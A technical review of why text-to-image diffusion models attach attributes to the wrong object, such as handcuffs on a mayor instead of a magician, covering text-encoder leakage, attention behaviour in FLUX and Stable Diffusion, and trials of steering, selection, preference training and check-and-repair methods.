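An attention map shows how much weight each image region gives to one word, but not what that word's values contain. If the text encoder has already mixed some of "handcuffed" into the numbers for "mayor", the mayor's region can receive handcuffs through the word "mayor" even though the map for "handcuffed" looks correct.

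### The first maps

In 2022, Hertz and colleagues published *Prompt-to-Prompt*, an editing method that stores the attention maps of one picture and reuses them with a changed prompt. The new picture shows what the new words describe but keeps the old layout. According to Zhang and colleagues, this work showed that the maps directly control where things appear. The evidence is strong because it comes from changing the maps, not just from looking at them. In the same year, Tang and colleagues presented DAAM, which combines the maps from the cross-attention layers of Stable Diffusion into one heat map per word.

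Layout is only part of binding, because the maps can put "ball" on the left and "dog" on the right while "red" spreads over both. *DALLE-2 is Seeing Double*, also from 2022, studied this kind of spreading by comparing prompts with the resulting pictures, since OpenAI had not released the inner workings of DALL-E 2. Besides adjectives such as "gold", it tested nouns that changed the look of something else in the picture. "A zebra and a street" produced a striped pedestrian crossing in ten of twelve pictures, while "a zebra and a gravel street" produced none. Across ten such pairs of prompts, the shared property appeared in 92.5% of the test pictures and 6.6% of the controls.

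In the oddest result, DALL-E 2 responded to the prompt "A tall, long-legged, long-necked bird and a construction site" by drawing both kinds of crane, the bird and the machine, and giving the bird's head and legs features of the machine. The word "crane" was not in the prompt, so no attention map for it could have explained this. The researchers suggested that DALL-E 2 first turns the prompt into concepts and then draws them, but they could not tell whether the fault lay in the text encoder, the image-making network or both.

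They also tried Stable Diffusion briefly and saw the problem less often. They attributed this partly to its weaker prompt understanding, since an attribute that doesn't affect the image cannot spread to anything in it. A lower leakage rate therefore doesn't always mean better binding.

### Words that change before the drawing starts

In *Follow the Flow*, Kaplan, Toker and colleagues (2025) examined the text encoder in models they could alter. They ran a full prompt through the encoder, kept the resulting numbers for one item, and replaced all the others with the numbers for blank text. They then generated a picture to see what the kept numbers contained. The numbers for "pool" alone produced a billiard table when the prompt was "a pool by a table", but a swimming pool when it was "a pool by a chair".

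Such mixing was uncommon. The team checked 15,950 pairs of items in ordinary test prompts for FLUX, whose main text encoder is the language model T5, and found visible traces of one item in the other in about 11% of them. The rate is approximate because the vision-language model that judged the pictures was right only 81% of the time in a small check against people. In "a green dog", the numbers for "dog" contained no trace of green. This means the attribute doesn't spread inside the encoder, but the image-making network still has to join "green" to "dog" and may join it to something else.

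Most of the harmful mixing that Kaplan and colleagues found involved words with two meanings. Starting from the prompts in *DALLE-2 is Seeing Double*, they assembled 110 prompts whose intended meaning was clear to people but which the model misinterpreted. For "a standing zebra to the right of a city bus station", for example, the model drew the zebra as a pedestrian crossing. In 93% of cases, the encoder's output for the ambiguous item already had the wrong meaning.

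The team then replaced those numbers with ones the encoder produced for "standing zebra" alone, and left the rest of the prompt as it was. Misreadings fell from 94% to 14% in FLUX-schnell, the fast version of the model, and from 79% to 20% in FLUX-dev. This is good evidence that the encoder caused most of these errors. However, the prompts were chosen because they fail, and they test word meanings, so they don't show how often the encoder moves a colour or a pair of handcuffs to the wrong person.

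In one example that does involve people, the prompt "a businessman on a runway" produced an airport runway, while "a businesswoman on a runway" produced a fashion runway. This happened because the word for the person had changed the numbers representing "runway". When the model instead used the numbers for "runway" by itself, the businesswoman appeared at an airport.

Older encoders have a different weakness. CLIP's encoder processes text from left to right, so the numbers for a word can reflect only that word and those before it. In the prompt about the mayor and the magician, "mayor" comes before "handcuffed", so its numbers cannot reflect that word. They could if the prompt were "A handcuffed stage magician shaking hands with a mayor", because "mayor" would come after "handcuffed".

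CLIP adds a marker to the end of every prompt. Because the marker comes after all the words, word order doesn't stop any of them from affecting it. When Kaplan and colleagues generated pictures from this marker alone, using the CLIP-based model SDXL-Turbo, 62% of the pictures matched the whole prompt, compared with 73% when they used all the words. A region of the picture that draws on the marker therefore receives information about everyone in the prompt. *Addressing Text Embedding Leakage in Diffusion-Based Image Editing* identifies such markers as the root cause when an edit meant for one object also changes another.

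Kaplan and colleagues did not find that the end marker dominates in Sana, a generator that uses a newer encoder, Google's language model Gemma, to process the prompt. But Sana mixed items in about 17% of pairs, more than FLUX did, and the influence ran only from earlier words to later ones.

Better encoders have not eliminated binding errors. *ORCA* (2026) concludes that the information needed for binding is present but in the wrong form, because encoders such as T5 are trained on language and the usual training of an image generator doesn't directly reward matching language to images. In its experiments, adding such a reward improved binding, though only in fairly small models.

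*CCG Diffusion* found a related difference when it tested the parts of its method separately. Rewriting the prompt to say where each object belongs improved Sana's colours about three times as much as Stable Diffusion's, while changes to attention tended to help Stable Diffusion more. One possible reason is that Sana's text encoder, Gemma, can represent the added instructions and Stable Diffusion's encoder, CLIP, cannot. If so, the weakest point in the process depends on the encoder, and a finding about Stable Diffusion may not apply to a model with a different encoder.

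### Warning signs and causes

Attention maps overlap when two words have high weights in the same region. In the worked example, the maps for "mayor" and "handcuffed" overlap on the mayor. This overlap could be why the image shows the mayor in handcuffs, but the overlap and the handcuffs could also both result from something else, such as mixed-up numbers from the encoder.

Cui, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *Diffusion Probe* that early attention maps can predict failure. In FLUX, pictures with missing objects or mismatched attributes tended to have early maps that were scattered over irrelevant regions, whereas good pictures tended to have concentrated ones. The team trained a small network to predict a finished picture's quality score from its early maps, and its predictions correlated with the real scores at more than 0.7. This is useful for abandoning bad pictures early, even though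 scattered attention may be only a symptom of failure and not its cause. In one example, FLUX failed to draw the building blocks in a playroom, and the map for "building blocks" may have been diffuse because no building blocks were taking shape.

*TIE* (2026) looks for warning signs even earlier, inside CLIP's text encoder. It uses first-layer attention between words as a signal of how firmly an attribute is attached to its object. This signal, too, correlates with errors but does not by itself show what causes them.

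Wu and Summa (2026), in *Where to Look Is Not How to Fix*, tested whether the place where a problem shows up is also the place to correct it. They compared 216 pairs of prompts, each with a common and a rare description of the same object, such as a red pizza and a blue one. Their measure of trouble in the text encoder asks how well the numbers for the whole prompt can be rebuilt from its parts:

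R = ‖h(full) − ĥ(attribute, object, context)‖ / ‖h(full)‖

Here h(full) is the encoder's output for "a studio photo of a blue pizza", and ĥ is the best reconstruction of it that a simple model can make from separate outputs for "blue", "pizza" and the rest. The double bars mean the size of a list of numbers. R is near 0 when the reconstruction closely matches the full output, and it rises when the combination produces something that can't be reconstructed from the parts.

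A score based mainly on R perfectly separated the rare prompts from the common ones before the model had drawn anything. Word frequency alone reached 0.79 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, so this result is less impressive than it sounds. More usefully, the R-based score also predicted which pictures would have binding failures, reaching 0.85 on the same scale.

Wu and Summa then trained small add-ons that made the encoder's output for the rare prompts more like its output for common ones. The output improved by their measure, but in a comparison on six prompts, the share of the object's pixels with the right colour fell. Changing cross-attention in the image-making network raised that share by 2.7 percentage points.

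The network in Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL first compresses the picture and then expands it. Attention differed most between common and rare prompts at the end of the compressing half, but strengthening the attribute word helped most, on average, in the expanding half. An analyst who corrected the layer with the largest difference in attention would probably have chosen one where the correction helped less.

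The improvement was small, and the differences between layers may not be statistically reliable. The examples also describe single objects, so they test whether "blue" reaches the pizza but not whether it goes to the plate instead. They also don't show that repairing the encoder's output is pointless. Wu and Summa mention an earlier method, WiCLP, that improved pictures this way because its developers trained it on the image-making network's results rather than on how tidy the encoder's numbers were.

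### What joint attention changed

Newer generators such as FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3 use joint attention, which applies the attention formula to a single list of words and regions, so a region draws on other regions as well as on words. Lv, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Cross-Modal Interaction in Multimodal Diffusion Transformers*, point out that the regions far outnumber the text positions. For a 1,024 by 1,024 pixel picture, FLUX has 4,096 regions and 512 text positions. The weights for each region must still add up to 1, so the words get a smaller share than they would in cross-attention.

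Suppose that the worked example keeps its ratio of eight to one, but the mayor's region also draws on 24 other regions, each with a score of 0. "Mayor" then drops from 0.67 to 0.21, "magician" from 0.09 to 0.03 and "handcuffed" from 0.24 to 0.08, while the other regions share the remaining 0.68. All three words lose the same proportion, so this dilution weakens the prompt's influence without favouring the wrong attribute. It could still contribute to misbinding by leaving more to the model's defaults.

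Lv and colleagues tested the effect of dilution by multiplying the scores between regions and words by a constant during the first tenth of the process. This sometimes distorted objects, so they also trained the model further to repair the damage. These are the results for FLUX on 100 prompts per attribute, where 1 is the best possible score:

| Version of FLUX | Colour | Shape | Texture |
|---|---|---|---|
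| Unchanged | 0.798 | 0.591 | 0.755 |
| Further training only | 0.805 | 0.592 | 0.759 |
| Further training, scores × 1.1 | 0.803 | 0.603 | 0.780 |
| Further training, scores × 1.2 | 0.839 | 0.634 | 0.790 |
| Further training, scores × 1.3 | 0.787 | 0.650 | 0.766 |

In the control (second row), further training alone achieved almost nothing, so most of the gain at 1.2 comes from the change in attention. At 1.3, the colour score is lower than the unchanged model's, so more attention to the words is not always better. With so few prompts, some of these differences may be due to chance.

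Maps are also harder to interpret in these models. *ConceptAttention* (Helbling, Meral and colleagues, 2025) measured how well different maps pick out objects in two groups of real photographs. Each map was scored from 0 to 100 on how much it overlaps with outlines drawn by people, though the scoring differed slightly between the two groups.

| Type of map | Photographs with one kind of object | Photographs with several kinds |
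|---|---|---|
| DAAM, using SDXL | 56.0 | 11.0 |
| Attention weights in FLUX | 54.8 | 27.0 |
| *ConceptAttention*, using FLUX | 76.5 | 51.4 |

*ConceptAttention* adds words such as "dog" and "sky" to the list so that they take in information from the picture without affecting it. It then compares the outputs of the attention formula, which include the values, rather than the weights alone. The older idea that a word corresponds to a region therefore still holds in newer models. But maps made from weights alone are least accurate for pictures that contain several things, which is where misbinding happens. If the map for "handcuffed" covers part of the mayor, the map itself may be imprecise. Helbling and colleagues tested how well the maps locate objects and did not examine binding errors.

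High attention weights can also be unrelated to the content. In *Exploring Attention Sinks in Text-to-Image Transformers from Diffusion and Autoregressive Models*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that attention in FLUX and similar models concentrates in the corners of the picture and near the point in the list where text and picture meet. *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Transformers* (2026) reports that interfering with the items that receive the most attention had no detectable effect on how well 553 pictures matched their prompts. A test on 24 prompts, some about colour binding, gave the same result but was too small to rule out a modest effect.

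Joint attention also complicates the order of cause and effect, because the numbers representing the words change as the picture develops, whereas in cross-attention they stay the same. *FairFlow* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports this change in Stable Diffusion 3 with prompts about occupations. The team compared a neutral prompt with two others, one adding a stereotypical attribute and the other its opposite. Early in the process, the numbers for the neutral prompt moved towards those for the stereotype. The team's explanation is that the half-formed picture already shows the stereotype and feeds it back into the words. They report that changing only the picture's side disrupts this loop, which supports their explanation over the possibility that the text drifts that way by itself.

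If this also happens with misplaced attributes, an attention map from late in the process is poor evidence of what caused the error. Once the mayor's wrists have begun to look handcuffed, the word "handcuffed" will match that region well as a result of the error.

### When the entities look alike

Features can also pass directly from one part of the picture to another. Dahary, Patashnik and colleagues (2024), in *Be Yourself*, attributed leakage between subjects to attention layers that blend their visual features. This would explain why a cow and a horse in one picture are more likely to exchange features than a cow and a tractor. A mayor and a magician are even more alike than a cow and a horse, at least early in generation, when the picture shows little more than two standing figures.

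Ventura, Toker and colleagues (2025), in *DeLeaker*, tested this explanation in FLUX. They collected pictures of similar animals whose features had blended, such as a horse with a cow's ears, and generated them again with three changes to attention. One change strengthened the link between each animal's region and its own name. Another cut the link between each region and the other animal's name. The last cut the strongest links between the two regions. A vision-language model then compared the new pictures with the old ones. The ratios that Ventura and colleagues published for each change work out at roughly these shares of pictures:

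| Change to attention | Better | No change | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 56% | 25% | 19% |
| Only strengthening links to the right name | 51% | 31% | 18% |
| Only cutting links to the wrong name | 33% | 48% | 19% |
| Only cutting links between the regions | 18% | 62% | 20% |

Cutting the links between the regions did as much harm as good, while strengthening the link to the right name achieved nearly as much as all three changes together. Ventura and colleagues conclude that leakage comes mainly from poor alignment between text and picture, but their results don't establish this. They cut only the strongest links between regions, because animals that touch or play need some connection, so features could still have passed through the weaker ones. Strengthening the link to "horse" might also overcome cow features however they reached the horse, so its success doesn't show that poor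 alignment caused the leakage.

The verdicts are also somewhat uncertain because the vision-language model agreed only moderately with people about how much a picture had changed. People rated the full method more favourably than the model did, seeing an improvement in 67.8% of cases. Ventura and colleagues treat this blending as a separate problem from attribute binding because their prompts name animals without describing them, so the findings may apply better to blended faces than to misplaced handcuffs.

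### The first few steps

An attribute that goes to the wrong region early is hard to move later, because the first steps settle the composition. Lv and colleagues looked at FLUX's estimate of the final picture at each step and found the arrangement of a chair and a table visible almost from the start. They changed attention in only the first three of thirty steps, and this still affected colours and shapes in the finished picture. *When Scene Text Hijacks the Scene* similarly found that suppressing the meaning of a sign's lettering in the early steps reduced leaks from it without destroying the lettering.

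*How Do Diffusion Classifiers Decide?* (2026) offers evidence from the same networks used as classifiers. A diffusion classifier adds noise to an existing picture and tests which caption best helps the network remove it. When a caption gave an attribute to one of two objects, the network also applied it to the other. On a scale where 1,000 is pure noise, the problem began at around 600 and grew towards 800, which corresponds to an early stage of generation. It disappeared when the researchers left the attribute out of the caption, so the word itself caused it. They trace the errors to colours and objects that often occurred together in training. This agrees with the tendency of misplaced attributes to follow familiar arrangements, though a classifier starts from a finished picture and a generator does not.

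### Harmful errors and closed models

The binding experiments by Kaplan, Wu, Lv, Ventura and their colleagues used prompts about pizzas, zebras, furniture and farm animals. None specifically examined misplaced injuries, restraints or crimes. The attention formula is the same for "handcuffed" as for any other word, so the same errors are possible. Their frequency could differ, for example because almost any man can wear handcuffs but few pizzas are blue.

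*FairFlow* comes closest to an analysis of harm, because it traces stereotypes that appear in response to benign prompts. Chen and colleagues generated pairs of pictures from the same noise, with prompts that named the same occupation but a different gender or ethnicity. They then copied only the image side of a single layer's output from the second run into the first. If the first picture came to resemble the second, that layer carried the attribute. Four layers stood out clearly in FLUX, while in Stable Diffusion 3 the influence was spread over six layers that stood out less. The researchers made all the substitutions in the first 30% of the generation process, so this test cannot show whether later steps matter less.

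These stereotypes come from association rather than misbinding, but researchers could use the same technique on the mayor and the magician. They could run one prompt in which the magician is handcuffed and another in which the mayor is, copy one layer at a time between the two runs, and see which layers move the handcuffs from one person to the other.

*What Concepts Lie Within?* (2026) also uses joint attention to study harm, but does so to detect and suppress risky content in the picture. In the mayor and magician example, such a method would also need to check who wears the handcuffs.

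Outsiders cannot run any of these tests on closed models such as GPT-Image-2 or Nano Banana, because the companies do not release the parameters. They can only change the prompt and compare the pictures. Kaplan and colleagues did this with Nano Banana, using their 110 prompts about ambiguous words. They wrote a second version of each prompt with a neutral context, such as bats flying above a football stadium instead of a baseball stadium. In 26% of cases, the model drew the intended meaning of the ambiguous word only in the neutral version. The rates for the two FLUX models were much higher, at 79% and 94%, but the comparison is unfair to FLUX because the team had built the set from prompts that open models got wrong.

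The rate rose to 42% when the ambiguous word came after the misleading context. A left-to-right encoder would produce this pattern, but the pictures alone can't confirm that Nano Banana has one. The same approach would work for misplaced attributes. If a closed model put the handcuffs on the mayor more often when the prompt mentioned the handcuffed magician first, that would suggest that the text encoder was responsible.

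## Trials of methods that improve binding

An attribute can end up on the wrong object because of the text encoder, the attention mechanism or the model's learned associations, and researchers have tried to address each of these causes. Some methods adjust attention during image generation, others train the model further or give it a better encoder and better captions, and others check the finished image and repair it. Most of the trials use coloured or textured objects, so they count errors but don't measure whether those errors would hurt anyone.

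### Steering attention during generation

Rassin and colleagues introduced SynGen in 2023, and many later methods derive from it. SynGen parses the prompt to find which noun each modifier belongs to. During generation, it pushes each modifier's attention map towards the map of its noun and away from the others.

To do this, a program needs a loss, a number that falls as the maps improve. In the prompt about the mayor and the handcuffed magician, the map for "handcuffed" should overlap with the map for "magician". Cosine similarity measures the overlap between two maps A and B:

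cos(A, B) = Σ A(u)B(u) / (‖A‖ ‖B‖)

The sum runs over all regions u of the picture, and the double bars mean the size of a map. The result is 0 if the maps share no regions and 1 if they have the same pattern. A loss of −cos(handcuffed, magician) would reward the right overlap, but a map that covers both men would also do fairly well. Adding a penalty for overlap with the mayor gives:

loss = 0.3 × cos(handcuffed, mayor) − cos(handcuffed, magician)

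The weight of 0.3 comes from a version of SynGen's loss in Shahabadi, Namazi and Soleymani Baghshah (2026), in *ATLAS*. In an invented example, a picture has only two regions, one for each man, and each man's map has 90% of its weight on his own region.

| Where the weight of "handcuffed" lies | Overlap with magician | Overlap with mayor | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on the mayor | 0.22 | 1.00 | 0.08 |
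| Half on each man | 0.78 | 0.78 | −0.55 |
| 90% on the magician | 1.00 | 0.22 | −0.93 |

Steering then adds a few operations to each generation step:

1. The network processes the half-formed picture, and the program records the attention maps.
2. The program computes the loss.
3. It works backwards through the network to find which small changes to the picture would lower the loss.
4. It makes those changes and removes noise as usual.

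The model's parameters stay the same. The extra time and memory go mainly into the backward pass.

*CoBind* refines the loss and its timing. For each entity, it calculates the share of an attribute's attention that falls inside that entity's region:

s(attribute, entity) = attention inside the region / all attention for the attribute

Its loss is −log(exp(s_own/τ) / Σ exp(s_k/τ)), where the sum covers every entity in the prompt and τ controls how strongly differences between their scores affect the loss. The loss is low only if the attribute's own entity scores well above the others. The program treats the regions as fixed when it calculates this loss, so it can't lower the loss by moving the magician to where the handcuffs are. It mainly adjusts positions in the first 30% of the process and attributes in the next 40%, then makes no adjustments in the last 30% so that textures can recover.

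*CoBind* shows large gains in its tables, but it also states that the exact improvements "will be added after the experiments are completed", so the figures can't count as evidence. The weaknesses it names are more useful because they follow from the design. When two entities belong to the same category, as in "a red dog and a blue dog", their maps may merge early on. Overlap is also a poor way to describe relations such as "wearing" or "holding", and a parsing error pushes an attribute towards the wrong entity. A prompt for a mayor and a handcuffed magician combines the first two problems, because both are men and one is wearing handcuffs.

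Steering looked less effective in an outside comparison. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring and Steering Diffusion*, tested several methods on the older model SDXL. One was Attend-and-Excite, a 2023 method that strengthens attention to neglected objects but does not tie attributes to them. With it, colour binding on GenEval rose from 21.25% to 24%, and the time per picture rose from 3.7 to 14.9 seconds. GenEval has 400 pictures for this task, so the gain is 11 pictures and could easily be chance. The T2I-CompBench++ score for positions such as left and right fell from 0.202 to 0.174.

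#### Choosing among partly drawn pictures

ATLAS uses attention losses to select pictures instead of steering them. Its two generators, Infinity and Switti, build a picture as a series of increasingly fine grids, so a program can inspect a coarse version before paying for the finer ones. Shahabadi and colleagues compared eleven binding losses for each of colour, shape and texture. For each prompt they generated three pictures with Infinity and had GPT-4o mini judge which of each pair fitted the prompt better. They then checked how often the picture with the lower loss partway through was also the better one at the end. They chose one loss per attribute on about 100 prompts and tested it on 50 new ones, where guessing would give 50%:

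| Attribute | Chosen loss | Infinity | 95% interval | Switti |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | SynGen's | 62.7% | 54.4–70.5% | 63.2% |
| Texture | CONFORM's, which contrasts matching and non-matching pairs | 60.3% | 51.2–69.2% | 62.2% |
| Shape | Distance between the centres of the maps | 54.0% | 44.6–62.8% | 55.0% |

Attention maps from partway through generation carry some information about colour, but using them to choose between two pictures still gives the worse one more than a third of the time. For shape, the result may be no better than guessing. The exact formula for the loss seems to matter less than which layers the maps come from. The five best colour losses averaged 65.1% accuracy, slightly more than SynGen's alone, whereas the accuracy of SynGen's loss dropped to 53.1% when it was computed from all 32 layers of Infinity instead of the first eight.

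In its smallest setting, ATLAS starts eight pictures and uses the losses to cut them to six, then four, then two. A separate model trained on human preferences then picks one to finish. Colour binding on GenEval rose from 0.59 to 0.65 for Infinity and from 0.33 to 0.42 for Switti. Starting 64 pictures instead of eight raised Switti's score to 0.45 but did not raise Infinity's any further. With ATLAS, Infinity took 6 seconds to produce a picture, up from 2.6 seconds without it but about half the time needed to complete all eight.

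A control that made random cuts but kept the same final choice helps show what attention contributes to ATLAS. On T2I-CompBench, Infinity's colour score was 0.749 without selection, 0.751 with random cuts and 0.765 with ATLAS. The control was run only once, so its small difference from ATLAS is uncertain.

Selection works only if the model generates at least one correct picture. Suppose it makes eight independent attempts. All eight fail in only 0.4% of cases if the model misplaces an attribute half the time, but in 66% of cases if it does so 95% of the time. Selection is therefore weakest when the model strongly tends toward one error, such as reverting to a stereotype.

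Neither trial counted harmful pictures from benign prompts, so a reduction in harm can only be inferred from the reduction in errors. Shahabadi and colleagues similarly warn that the composition scores they report do not measure misleading imagery or bias.

### Further training on preferences and rewards

Further training costs a lot once but adds nothing to the time per picture afterwards. One approach shows the model a right and a wrong version of the same thing. Liu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Text-to-Image Generation Via Region-aware Bimodal Direct Preference Optimization*, call their version BiDPO. They produced the training data automatically:

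1. They collected 49,725 captions about colours, shapes, positions and similar features, and had FLUX.1-dev draw two to four pictures for each.
2. Detection software found the objects, and a vision-language model described what each picture really showed. This gave a new caption that matched the picture even if FLUX had made a mistake.
3. The same model proposed a change, such as a different colour, and an editing model changed the picture to match.
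4. For pictures of two objects, the team also wrote captions with the attributes swapped or with one attribute on both objects. "A red ball and a blue cube" became "a blue ball and a red cube" or "a red ball and a red cube".
5. A vision-language model checked the results, and the team discarded mismatches.

During training, the network estimates the noise in a picture twice, once with the right caption and once with the wrong one. The program compares its errors with those of a frozen copy of the original model:

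loss = −log σ(k × [gain with right caption − gain with wrong caption])

Here "gain" is how much smaller the network's error is than the copy's, k is a scaling factor, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls when the right caption becomes more helpful to the network than the wrong one. Each pair of pictures is used in both directions, so the wrong caption for one picture is the right caption for the other. For most kinds of change, errors outside the changed objects count half as much as errors inside them.

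Training SDXL this way took 13 hours on four H100 processors. On T2I-CompBench, the colour score rose from 58.9 to 79.4, shape from 46.9 to 60.5 and texture from 53.1 to 71.4. On GenEval, however, colour binding only rose from 0.19 to 0.22. The method depends heavily on using both directions. Training with wrong captions but without the paired picture reduced the overall GenEval score from 53.3 to 4.7.

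#### Training to the test

The gap between the two benchmarks makes it unclear whether BiDPO taught SDXL to bind attributes or to handle prompts like those in T2I-CompBench. Liu and colleagues took 5,600 of their captions from that benchmark. They describe these as the test set in their main text and as the training set in their appendix. The appendix is probably right, because the benchmark's current version has 8,000 prompts, of which 2,400 are for testing, leaving 5,600. But the model still trained on prompts of the same type as those used to test it. The benchmarks also use different scoring software, so this familiarity may not explain the whole gap.

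GenEval offers another clue, because it separately tests whether a model draws two objects when the prompt gives them no colours. A method can raise the binding score simply by drawing the missing object more often. Dividing one score by the other gives a rough idea of how well a model binds colours when both objects are there:

| Model and method | Both objects drawn | Colours bound correctly | Second divided by first |
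|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL with BiDPO | 68% → 86% | 19% → 22% | 0.28 → 0.26 |
| SDXL with Attend-and-Excite | 81% → 84% | 21% → 24% | 0.26 → 0.29 |
| SDXL with Diffusion DPO | 81% → 92% | 21% → 19% | 0.26 → 0.20 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with DRM | 78% → 93% | 52% → 70% | 0.67 → 0.75 |

By this measure, BiDPO's gain on GenEval comes from fewer omissions, not better binding. The third row is from the comparison by Wang and colleagues. Diffusion DPO, which trains on people's general preferences between pictures, raised SDXL's overall GenEval score from 55.9 to 60.7, but colour binding got slightly worse. The pictures people prefer therefore don't necessarily have attributes on the right objects.

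#### Rewards at every step

The largest gain in binding, shown in the last row, comes from a reward model, a program that scores pictures so that a generator can learn to produce higher-scoring ones. Most reward models score only the finished picture, and the training then treats every generation step as equally responsible for the score. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *DRM*, built one that can also score unfinished pictures. They took most of the network of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, added a part that outputs a score, and trained it on 1.4 million samples, each containing two pictures with noise added and a record of which one people preferred.

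The generator then learns step by step. From one half-formed picture, it produces six possible next versions, and the reward model scores each. The training program calculates how far each score lies from the group's average:

advantage = (score − mean score) / standard deviation of the scores

It then makes versions with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. Colour binding on GenEval rose from 0.52 to 0.70, and the overall score from 0.63 to 0.78. In one published example, the prompt asked for a black kite and a green bear, and the bear came out green only after training.

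The reward model learned from human preferences and not from GenEval's scoring software, so the improvement is less likely to come from training to the test. But Zhang and colleagues give no GenEval result for ordinary training with the same reward model, so the step-by-step method may not account for all of the improvement. In their tests of general picture preference, it did only slightly better than ordinary training. The reward model is also less reliable early in generation, when the pictures are very noisy and much of the layout is settled. It picked the picture that people preferred 65% of the time at that stage, compared with 74% when the pictures were clean.

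Training the reward model for one pass through the data used 64 H20 processors. Ordinary training then needed about 3.5 times as much processor time as the step-by-step method to reach the same reward.

The trials of BiDPO and DRM measured composition and picture quality. They do not show whether a benign prompt produces fewer harmful pictures after the training. BiDPO's training examples cover colours, shapes and textures rather than restraints or injuries.

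### Better encoders and more detailed captions

Developers can also train the model with a stronger text encoder or more detailed captions. They replace the CLIP encoder with a large language model and train the image-making network, or a small connecting part, to use its output. For the captions, they use a vision-language model to describe every training picture again in detail. A caption such as "two men at a party" leaves out who is wearing the hat, so a network can do well on it without learning to bind hats to people. Describing each man separately makes that binding useful during training.

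Published scores suggest that changing the encoder can improve binding, but they can't separate its effect from differences in training data and settings. In a table by Liu and colleagues, ELLA, a 2024 method that connects a language model to an existing image generator, scored 72.6 for colour on T2I-CompBench, compared with 58.9 for SDXL. A larger image network did not improve colour binding in the Stable Diffusion 3.5 family. The large version scored 0.47 in the table by Zhang and colleagues, below the medium version's 0.52.

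In a control experiment with BiDPO's data, Liu and colleagues trained SDXL in the ordinary way on the new, accurate captions, without any wrong versions. The colour score on T2I-CompBench barely changed (58.9 before, 58.7 after), and colour binding on GenEval went from 0.19 to 0.20. The training was short and used a small add-on to a finished model, so the experiment doesn't rule out a benefit from detailed captions when a developer trains a model from the beginning. It does suggest that the model learns less from correct descriptions alone than from contrasting them with wrong ones.

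These methods are the most expensive if they require training a new generator, and for a closed model, only the developer can attempt them. A better encoder can also fail in new ways. Kaplan and colleagues found that Sana's language-model encoder mixed items more often than FLUX's older encoder. The ELLA comparison and the caption experiment are about objects, so they provide no direct evidence about harm.

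### Generating, checking and repairing

The last family treats the generator as fallible and inspects its work. *EPIC* describes a recent example:

1. A language model turns the prompt into a fixed list of requirements, such as "two motorcycles" or "the violin is black". It also rewrites the prompt in up to eight more descriptive ways.
2. The generator draws a picture from one of the rewritten prompts.
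3. Software checks each requirement separately. For an attribute, it cuts out the object with a little of its surroundings and measures how well the cut-out matches the description. Each requirement counts as satisfied, uncertain or violated.
4. If every requirement is satisfied, the user gets the picture. If a colour is wrong, an editing model changes it. If the layout is wrong, or an edit has failed without progress, the generator starts again.
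5. After 32 attempts at most, the program returns the best picture so far.

The researchers tested this method on GenEval 2 with the generator FLUX.2-Klein-9B and compared it with other ways of using extra computing time. "Best of 32" generates 32 complete pictures and uses a vision-language model to choose the best one. T2I-Copilot and RAISE are earlier methods that check pictures and repair them.

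| Method | Whole prompt score | Attributes correct | Seconds per picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.2-Klein-9B, one attempt | 34.2% | 88.9% | 4.3 |
| Best of 32 | 41.6% | 91.1% | 153 |
| T2I-Copilot | 36.6% | 93.3% | 127 |
| RAISE | 52.2% | 95.6% | 718 |
| EPIC | 71.5% | 92.2% | 176 |
| FLUX.2-dev, one attempt | 42.1% | 95.1% | 66 |

EPIC doubled the score for whole prompts, mostly by raising the share of correct counts from 57.6% to 85%. Attribute errors fell by only about 30%. RAISE cut attribute errors by about 60%. A single attempt by the larger FLUX.2-dev cut them by 56% and took less than half as long as EPIC. A developer who cares only about attributes would do better to use the larger model.

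In an audit judged by GPT-5.6 Sol, 98.5% of the attributes that EPIC's software passed were correct. But the software passed only 51% of the correct attributes, so it wasted many attempts on pictures that needed no repair. It was worst at actions and roles, where it passed 37% of the correct ones and 19% of those it passed were wrong. The list of requirements was complete for 97.6% of the GenEval 2 prompts but for only 73.5% of the more varied prompts in DrawBench, another test set. In a blind comparison on DrawBench, 25 volunteers showed no clear preference for EPIC's pictures over those from a single attempt, either for quality or for fit to the prompt.

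In the audit of EPIC pictures that the original GenEval had failed, GPT-5.5 passed 75 of the 90 colour-binding pictures. If GPT-5.5's judgements and GenEval's passes were correct, EPIC's failure rate for colour binding was about 4%, not 22.5%.

#### How a repair could miss the mayor

*EPIC* reports no test of harmful outputs, and its design shows why fewer errors on a benchmark might not mean fewer defamatory pictures. For a prompt that asks for a mayor shaking hands with a handcuffed magician, its list of requirements would include a mayor, a magician in handcuffs and a handshake. The list forbids something only when the prompt explicitly rules it out, so a picture with both men in handcuffs would meet every requirement.

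If only the mayor wore handcuffs, the software should detect that the magician's were missing. But it keeps some of the surroundings when it cuts out an object, and in a handshake the mayor's wrist is right next to the magician's. The software could therefore mistake the mayor's handcuffs for the magician's. Even if it detected that the magician's were missing, it would instruct the editing model to put handcuffs on the magician and leave everything else alone. That would turn a swap into leakage, with both people in handcuffs, and the mayor would still look like a prisoner.

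Colour benchmarks rarely expose this problem because both objects usually have a required colour. If green spreads to a kite that should be black, the image fails the check on the kite's colour. But the prompt specifies nothing about the mayor that handcuffs would contradict, so no check fails when they appear on the mayor. A developer could fix this by adding, for each damaging attribute, a question about every other person in the picture, but this would mean more checks and more false alarms.

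### From fewer errors to less harm

Methods that improve binding should reduce harm from misbinding, because that harm requires a binding error. A picture that puts the handcuffs on the magician doesn't defame the mayor, and one that keeps the stage blood on the knife doesn't make the bystander look injured. If a method lowers the error rate for a particular prompt, and the remaining errors are no worse than before, it must also lower this kind of harm for that prompt. No filter has to recognise the harm, which is an advantage when nothing in the picture alone looks wrong.

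The weakness of this evidence is that results on one set of prompts may not hold for another. In the invented scenario with one million prompts, halving misbinding prevented no harm when only harmless errors disappeared. Similarly, a method could halve the errors involving coloured objects but leave most of the errors involving people uncorrected.

These methods may help less with combinations that go against a common pattern. Wang and colleagues argue that possible combinations are practically unlimited, so training-based methods often generalise poorly to combinations missing from the training data. Selection and repeated attempts help least when the model nearly always reverts to the familiar arrangement, and steering has trouble with entities of the same kind. None of the trials reports separate results for combinations that go against a common pattern, so the size of the problem is unknown.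 It could be small, since frequent errors also leave more room for improvement.

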